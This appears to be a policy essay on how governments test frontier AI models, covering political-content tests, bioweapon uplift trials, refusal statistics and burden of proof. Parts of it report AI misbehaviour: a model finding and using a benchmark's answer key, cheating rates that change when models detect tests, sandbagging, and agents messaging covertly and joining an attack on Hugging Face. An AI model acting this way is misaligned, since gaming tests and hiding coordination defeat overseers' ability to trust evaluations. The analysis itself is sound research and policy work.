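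If a user asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a frank account of the massacre would count against the model in a Chinese assessment, while the official version would count against it in CAISI's. The same training that helps a company get its Chinese filing number therefore lowers its model's American score. The two tests are similar in form, though. In both, officials choose the sensitive subjects, testers put a bank of questions to the model, and the result is a percentage. A theory of national styles would not predict this similarity between Washington and Beijing.

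CAISI can reply that that evaluation marked accuracy, whereas the Chinese standard can penalise a true statement. This is a real difference, since soldiers did kill protesters in Beijing. But somebody still has to choose which falsehoods to look for, and CAISI did not score American models for repeating misleading claims by the US government. Its December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also used a looser measure, the average share of CCP "talking points" that a model's answers agreed with. The model scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added new questions since September, so it warned readers not to compare the September and December scores directly.

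European governments have their own worries about political content. Just Security's August 2026 article *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. *Guided Intelligence*, on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, describes tests in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. It identifies a gap in the EU's AI Act, because Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives without knowing where a chatbot came from. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a different result. A DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model *distilled* from it, meaning trained on its answers, responded that there was. Both findings can be right because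 developers can build on a model in many ways. A model's score on political content is therefore poor evidence about products derived from it.

### Later tests of Chinese models

| Model | Date of CAISI's findings | Main result | Score for state narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
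| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | None |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), tested with AISI | July 2026 | Well below the best American models at hacking | None |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking | None; the assessment covered hacking |

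The eight-month figure comes from a method that examiners use to score students. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). CAISI fits these values to all the results and converts capability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

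DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro only about two months behind. Both sides may have reported their results accurately. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test, where V4 Pro got 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 91. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro got 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 got 60. CAISI's estimate is the better one because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and because developers cannot train a model on private questions they have never seen. But outsiders have to rely on CAISI's account of what those questions were.

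CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favorable to a Chinese developer than the DeepSeek evaluation was. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests. But it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, and it never refused to develop a working attack when the request did not sound criminal.

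For these safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights but tested the American models with their developers' filters on. It acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is unfair to Z.ai as a test of how careful the companies are, but fair enough as a measure of danger, because a criminal can download the weights and run them without any filter.

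### How a number loses its conditions

In June 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on national security, wrote that "DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The figure came from CAISI, which had compared one DeepSeek model with a set of American models nine months earlier. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each important Chinese release, which would keep such figures current.

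Just Security published a similar argument by the person who wrote the CNAS report and had led AI diplomacy at the State Department. The article calls Chinese models' safeguards "consistently weak", although CAISI had described GLM-5.2's performance as mixed a month before. It also says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated. The results could not persuade foreign governments during that time.

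When the Chinese magazine *文化纵横* published a translation of the CNAS report in September 2026, it warned readers that the report did not represent objective fact and told them to read it critically. That is sensible advice about any think tank's report on a rival country, but readers would have a better reason to believe or reject the findings if a Chinese laboratory reran the tests.

The results on GLM-5.3 are more convincing because several testers reached similar conclusions. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly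 available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because Z.ai published the weights, anyone with enough computers, including testers in China, can repeat work like this, whereas outsiders would need the developer's permission to do the same with a closed American model.

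Some American politicians doubt that tests can settle whether a model is safe. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, warning that their behaviour may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is a reasonable worry about backdoors, but taken strictly it means that no test result could clear a Chinese model, and a Chinese official could say the same about an American one. The report also has a classified annex, which foreign governments and companies cannot assess.

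### Ten governments test the same models

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have run joint exercises mainly to find out whether different institutes get the same result from the same test.

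| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages | Small differences in method changed the results |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automatic graders were not equally reliable everywhere |
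| July 2025 | Open and closed models acting as agents, on data leaks, fraud and hacking | Agent tests were too immature for the scores to be the main result |

The second exercise, which Singapore led, used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in languages including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Translators also had to adapt the prompts to local conditions, since a request for help with fraud may need to mention a local bank or a local kind of identity card to make sense. People and another AI model then graded the answers. If a chatbot replies in Telugu with a polite refusal followed by half of the forbidden instructions, a human may fail the answer while the automatic grader passes it because of the refusal. The institutes concluded that they needed translations that suit the culture, clearer guidelines for human graders and better tests of the automatic ones.

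CAISI's own documents show how much test scores depend on the set-up. GLM-5.2's scores in mathematics fell by 5 to 10 per cent when testers left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also says that its scores for models on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because it gives the models different instructions, tools and limits on computing. In CAISI's July 2026 report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing software attacks. It scored 24 per cent in a comparison that CAISI and AISI published two weeks later. That small difference would change the verdict if a regulator had set a pass mark between the two scores.

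UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) one week after Kimi K3's release. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The agencies called these results preliminary and assessed only cyber capabilities. The assessment shows that two governments can agree on a test and publish its results within days, though these two already had a close relationship.

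In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The word "safety" had become awkward for the US government. In February, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The new name also describes the work better, since the members can agree on how to measure a model while disagreeing about how safe it must be. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions about measuring AI, according to NIST, CAISI's parent body.

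China is not a member. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes China's counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Just Security article proposes bringing testers from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan into joint assessments, to make American restrictions harder to dismiss as protectionism. That might persuade a neutral country such as Brazil, but it would be unlikely to persuade Beijing, which does not recognise Taiwan's government and would see the testers as American partners.

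### A report from a hundred experts

The International AI Safety Report tries to establish what is known without asking governments to agree on what to do. Countries commissioned it at the 2023 summit in Britain, and Yoshua Bengio leads the writing. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. China was one of those countries, so the report reaches officials whom the testing network does not.

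Governments choose panel members, but the writers decide what goes into the text. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the writers may use work that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it original, influential and open about its methods and limits. This is hard to avoid because developers publish much of the important evidence themselves, but it makes readers depend more on the writers' judgement. Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of views. For example, it records that some experts consider loss of human control implausible and others consider it likely.

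The second edition, published in February 2026, concluded that models were improving quickly in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, but unevenly. It found that tests before release did not reliably predict how a model would behave in use, and that some models could tell when they were being tested. Skilled attackers could still get past most safeguards. The report was the broadest expert agreement available, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU. The US government, which oversees most of the leading developers, had supported the first edition but did not back the second. The report also became dated quickly, as Anthropic announced Mythos two months later.

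Bommasani considers it the best synthesis of the evidence but says it does not create consensus. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to create that consensus. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and he argues that no other body can bring so many AI scientists together or speak for them with as much authority.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau selects them for expertise and for balance between regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors debate until they reach a reasoned agreement, rather than voting. If they cannot agree, they may set out rival interpretations, and they express the uncertainty in fixed terms tied to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least a 66 per cent chance. Fixed terms could improve AI reports, in which one expert's "plausible" may be another's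 "unlikely".

A conference would have some advantages over a panel of nominees. Chinese researchers write many of its papers, and a government cannot remove a finding by declining to nominate anyone. But the industry pays for much of the conference and employs many of the attendees. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this, as they do in peer review. Such rules deal better with a reviewer's friendship with an author than with an assumption most of the profession shares. Governments would also find it easier to ignore a statement from scientists they did not choose. The IPCC's influence depends a good deal on governments taking part, which would be hard for a conference to copy.

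### What other countries can use

Testing methods cross borders most easily. CAISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, the British institute's free software, and used a British cyber range to test a Chinese model. An agency can adopt a tool like Inspect without trusting its makers, because the agency can read the code.

Experts in another country can also use raw results, and judge them by their own standard, if the results come with the prompts, settings and grading rules.

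Incident reports may persuade foreigners better than either, since an accident can refute a claim that the precautions work. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, bring together the summer's escapes from test environments. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages in a shared software service in May, but the company's security monitoring did not set off a broad investigation until 19 July. Some 1,200 agents eventually shared over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined in attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's first account described a smaller incident, and the full scale emerged only after further work by OpenAI and the testing organisation METR, so a foreign regulator should treat a company's first report as a starting point. Lu and Bengio want countries to collect such evidence in a common form, with names and trade secrets removed, because no single country sees enough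 failures to learn from its own.

Thresholds set in one country are unlikely to persuade another because they include a decision about how much risk to accept and, in the political tests, about what people may say. Trust in a test also depends on who controls the agency that runs it, so the White House's influence over CAISI will worry foreign officials even if nobody ever alters a score. A government may share classified findings with a close ally's intelligence service, but those findings cannot persuade the ally's public or a court.

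### Accept a foreign test or repeat it?

Under *mutual recognition*, countries agree to accept each other's tests. Chemical safety provides a precedent. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed methods and standards of practice, which saves companies from paying for the same animal study several times. Each government still decides what the data mean and sets its own threshold for restricting a chemical. The system depends on inspectors who visit the laboratories, and AI testing has nothing comparable. Scholefield and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to make AI evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, so countries have fewer sound tests to accept from one another.

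How many mistakes a repeated test catches depends on how much it differs from the first. Suppose each of two institutes has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If half of that 20 per cent comes from a shared flaw, such as a weak benchmark they both use, both will miss it about 11 per cent of the time. If they share every assumption, the repetition adds nothing. AISI and CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, though AISI's judgement applies to its narrower tasks. Their agreement is reassuring, but it would be more so if they did not use so much of the same software.

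The network's work on common methods makes results easier to compare, but it also makes the institutes more likely to fail in the same way. For routine measurements, such as a score on a public benchmark, the gain in comparability is probably worth that risk, and ten governments have little reason to each pay for the same test. But if a claim that a model cannot help someone make a nerve agent is wrong, the result could be disastrous, so at least two teams should look for the capability, each using its own methods.

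Small countries cannot afford to do this for every model. The Just Security article estimates that CAISI alone would need $60 million a year for regular testing. A small country could instead accept a foreign test and rerun a small part of it. If a tester had misreported 10 per cent of its results, checking 30 at random would give about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported result. AI models do not always answer the same way twice, so a mismatch would call for a closer look but would not prove dishonesty. A university could check an open-weight model in a few days, but for a closed model the country would first have to persuade the developer, and perhaps the US government, to grant access.

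## What can each kind of evidence show about a frontier model?

Repeating a test in another country is useful only if the test bears on the claim in dispute. Suppose a developer says that its new model does not give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. Before anyone can test this inability claim, they have to work out who counts as a novice, how much help is serious, and what the same person could do with a search engine. Testers usually measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do with the model than similar people do without it.

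This claim would be assessed differently in American courts, under European standards, in safety cases, with Chinese question banks and in classified tests. For example, the result of one 2025 experiment could be interpreted differently under each approach.

### An experiment with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a working biology laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how somebody might build a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The team randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers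 that normally block dangerous requests. Staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main measure of success in advance.

That measure was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

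Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than a measure registered in advance, but it uses far more of the data.

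The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the lower rates observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore inconclusive.

The result is also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right DNA fragments. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so poor laboratory technique looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, which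 puts the success rate among them at 41 per cent. The models had often given wrong advice, and had made mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but nobody has yet repeated the laboratory work with them to measure it.

Some developers have stopped making the claim. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards for Fable 5.1, the public version.

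### Five readings of one result

An American court would consider the claim after someone had been hurt or an attorney general had accused the developer of misleading the public. Lawyers could demand every uplift test the developer had run, including unpublished ones. A plaintiff suing over an injury normally has to prove that the model more likely than not contributed to it, so an inconclusive uplift trial helps the developer. The developer's expert would cite the ratio of 0.79, far below the doubling of risk that many courts treat as a benchmark. The plaintiff's expert would reply that the interval reaches 2.62, and would probably rely more on the attacker's own chats. In a suit over misleading claims, an inconclusive trial could hurt the developer. If the developer had relied on the trial to advertise its model as no help to a novice, the government could argue that the claim had no reasonable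 basis, because the trial would probably have missed a doubling.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office would ask whether the developer had tested this model or an older one, and whether the testers had tried as hard as a real attacker would. Trial participants had four hours of training in using AI models and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. A determined criminal would prepare more, so the developer would need better evidence.

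A future harmonised standard could move that burden. If it set out how to run an uplift trial, a developer that followed it would get the presumption of conformity. The standard would also have to specify how precise the answer must be. Hong and colleagues randomised their participants, registered their plans and kept the assessors blind, but still could not answer the main question. Under a standard that specified only the procedure, their trial would count as good evidence of safety.

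A safety case can include that precision. The developer would set a limit on how much the AI can help, such as doubling a novice's chance of success. The trial would then support the claim only if the whole interval lay below 2, which it does not. It would pass with a limit of 3, so the developer should have to choose the limit before seeing the results. Precision also requires a large trial. If novices really succeed 6.6 per cent of the time with or without AI, a trial needs about 460 people in each group, six times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of producing an interval below 2.

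Governments can pay for some of this work. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of AI and hacking with 157 people, which AISI commissioned. But AISI has no power to reject a safety case, so it could only say that it was unconvinced by one.

The trial would not help a Chinese official apply the published rules, which concern what a model answers rather than what people manage to do with the answers. None of the 31 listed risks is a biological weapon. If the authorities added biological weapons to the list and kept the 90 per cent pass mark, a model could give harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 weapons questions and still pass. But a question bank avoids one problem with human trials, where a knowledgeable model can look harmless because the participants lack laboratory skills.

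The classified American tests cover only hacking. If officials extended them to biology, they could use material that no public trial could, such as the details of past weapons programmes. Formally, the burden of proof is on the government, so an inconclusive result favours release. But the Fable 5 case suggests that a demonstration that the model helps with one dangerous step could outweigh the whole trial, and if the demonstration were secret, the developer might never learn what it was.

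| Kind of evidence | What someone must produce | Who decides | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Internal tests, chat logs and expert opinion | Judge and jury | Usually the plaintiff | An unpublished test in which the model gave serious help |
| Standards and the EU's Code | A documented test and reasons for accepting the remaining risk | The AI Office | The developer, unless it has followed a harmonised standard | Proof that testers tried less hard than an attacker would, or tested a different model |
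| Safety case | An argument with a limit on acceptable help | A regulator, if the law provides one | The developer | A plausible range of results that goes above the limit |
| Fixed state test | Scores on a bank of questions | The CAC | The developer | A score below the mark, or bad answers to officials' own questions |
| Classified test | Access to the model | The NSA and other officials | On paper the government, in practice perhaps the developer | A demonstration that outsiders may never see |

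The burden of proof affects the outcome more than any national preference for numbers or for experts. Even if everyone agreed that Hong and colleagues did careful work and that their main result was inconclusive, an American plaintiff relying on that result would probably lose, and so would a developer relying on it in a safety case.

### What a percentage leaves open

Most developers support the claim with tests that are much cheaper than a human trial. Suppose testers make 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. At 95 per cent confidence, the model could therefore still fail 0.3 per cent of the time, which would mean 3,000 dangerous answers in a million real requests. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials, so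 testers would need about three million to bring it down to one in a million.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the test requests resemble real ones. Both assumptions are doubtful. If the 1,000 requests are reworded versions of 50 originals, testers may learn little more from them than from the 50, in which case the limit rises to about 6 per cent. Attackers also look for requests that work instead of picking them at random, and may find a whole family of requests that the testers never thought of.

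Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie warns against copying that figure for AI, because AI has neither the accident records nor the well-defined kinds of failure that make it meaningful for aircraft. A capable model can also receive a practically unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can cover them all.

The Chinese standard's pass mark for answers is 90 per cent. A model that scores exactly that on 1,000 questions has a measured failure rate of 10 per cent. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate is roughly 8 to 12 per cent. A model whose true rate is 11 per cent would pass by chance about one time in six. If the company may try three times with fresh questions, its chance of passing at least once is over 40 per cent.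 The interval accounts only for chance in which questions are drawn. It doesn't correct for a bank full of easy questions, or for a model that has already trained on them.

Safeguards raise a different problem because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the 99 per cent refusal rate in the nerve-agent example and to the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 before its return.

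Treating attempts as independent could overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A filter that reliably recognises one technique will block it every time, so repeating it gains the attacker nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. The developer may also notice the attempts and close the account long before the hundredth. The refusal rate alone is therefore weak evidence. A report should also give the number of attempts a skilled attacker needed and what the developer's staff saw during the attack.

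### Models that recognise a test

These calculations also assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. The team, which included two researchers from AISI, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They then calculated how often each model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model scored highest among those from the same company.

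A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and neither ability proves that it acts differently when tested. There is some evidence that models do. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was facing, found the answer key and used it. The paper also cites work by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation.

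Newer models may respond more strongly to being told that a task is part of a benchmark. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports adding a line to a programming task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 per cent of runs to 7 per cent, but had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 per cent to 53. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

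Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model, found that in 43 per cent of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company said little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore have no figure they can use to correct the test scores for this effect.

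The evidence is mixed on how much it matters when a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model's aims are acceptable, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was probably the right decision, but it won't satisfy a regulator that needs an answer by launch day.

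A model is less likely to recognize a test of the bioweapon claim when the test is a human trial. A novice who uploads a photograph of some cells and asks why they are dying looks much like any student, whereas a bank of 1,000 weapons questions is easy to recognize as a test. Test recognition is therefore a bigger worry for fixed government tests, and for safety cases that rely on question banks, than for the experiment by Hong and colleagues.

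### Tests that miss what a model can do

Human trials are weaker at drawing out a model's full ability. A model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but more often people don't know how to use it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't drawing on the models' full ability.

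The same thing may have happened in the laboratory. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models find mistakes. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so telling participants to ask more questions might not have changed much. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of the skill they lacked is learned by watching.

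We can't tell from these results whether the small effect in the laboratory or the large one at the computer is closer to the effect on a real attacker. On-screen questions don't test how people cope with contaminated samples or unsteady hands. The laboratory trial, with undergraduates working four hours a day, doesn't account for an attacker's motivation or for the tools that others may build on top of a model months after its release. In a post on METR's website (2026), one of the trial's senior authors calls randomised trials "first among equals" but warns that they may underestimate what a model can do in the real world.

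Such trials are also slow, as the post explains. This one took a team of four more than a year, whereas companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and found that those with technical specialisms tended to value research on human subjects less. The sample came mostly from one conference's network. If the pattern is general, an agency full of computer scientists may prefer benchmarks to trials with human subjects whichever country it is in, and apparent national differences could come from whom agencies hire.

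### Capabilities and aims

Testers can prove that a model has a capability by getting it to use that capability once, whether or not the model knows it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore class claims that a model *can* do something as stable, but only for the conditions in which testers saw it happen. Proving that a model lacks a capability is much harder, but testers can improve their chances by using experts or by training the model on similar tasks.

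That remedy is not available for claims about a model's aims, such as "this model will not deceive its users", because training a model to behave differently may change the aims that testers wanted to observe. Testers would also expect good behaviour during a test from both a model with acceptable aims and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot separate the two if a model can pick up any clue that distinguishes tests from use. The argument also covers fragile models that misbehave in unfamiliar settings without any strategy.

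Vishwarupe and colleagues show how a model could then pass a test and still scheme too often in ordinary use. They call *T* − *D* the *evaluation differential*, where *T* is how often a model schemes in tests and *D* is how often it does so in ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, below a limit of 10 per cent. If other evidence shows that testing lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, then *D* is 25 per cent and the model breaks the limit. Repeating the same test would only give a more precise estimate of the 5 per cent.

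The "other evidence" is hard to find. Researchers can change a prompt so that it looks more or less like a test, as in the LessWrong experiment, or they can alter the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it acted in the test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had hidden, and an outside evaluator would need access to the model's weights. The AI Office can demand that access and a court might order it, but the Chinese filing rules don't require anything similar.

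Evidence from real use avoids part of the problem. In its September report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by its models' aims from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The company changed its mind because of incidents in which models did something nobody had planned to measure. But relying on incidents is dangerous, because they provide information only after something has gone wrong.

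A model's score on a measure of alignment can also depend on its *scaffold*, the software and instructions around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) tested the same scaffold on different models. The scaffold raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. A safety claim about a model's aims should therefore name the whole system, not just the model. This weakens any certificate that a regulator issues once and a developer applies to every product it builds.

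### How much proof before acting?

If the evidence is this uncertain, governments could wait for better evidence or act on what they have. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell objected in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting the standard too high can stop governments from obtaining the evidence needed to meet it.

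Casper and colleagues begin their argument with where the evidence comes from. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited such gaps in the evidence by calling for more research while they fought regulation. Companies also have a reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns staff against describing dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might show the document to a jury.

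Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between rules about *what* developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, and rules about *how* they do it, such as a duty to register the model and report on its risks. Poor evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, since these produce evidence and cost much less. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. Several others have since become law in California.

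Bommasani, the same sixteen co-authors and three others set out a fuller position in July 2025. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and recommended incentives for pre-release testing, more disclosure, post-release monitoring and legal protection for outside researchers. These recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 measures. They also listed several authors' jobs at technology companies, after Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 article for omitting them. The groups still differ in emphasis. Bommasani's group wants policy to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools, while Casper and colleagues worry that opponents of regulation will demand a precise estimate of it before agreeing to anything.

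The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good example of a marginal-risk test, because it compares AI with the internet. It could detect so little, and its models are so old, that a legislator who wanted strong proof would be wrong to cite it as a reason not to restrict models. It does support the kind of rule that both groups favour, which could require developers to disclose their uplift trials and contribute to regular new ones. The METR post suggests running new trials about every six months.

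Neither position settles the harder decision of whether to stop a particular release. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone such a restriction, and a biological attack could happen in the meantime. Bommasani's group suggests *if-then* protocols, in which a government decides how it will respond to a finding before anyone knows the result. For instance, it might require stronger safeguards if a new trial found that AI raised novices' success by 15 percentage points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a more extreme finding, a fivefold uplift, would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

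Such a rule would at least make everyone state the burden of proof in advance. But a trial's results come out months after the model it tested went on sale. The METR post therefore advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they need them, and accepts the delay only for releases that a developer can partly reverse. A developer can tighten the filters on a closed model in a few days but cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.
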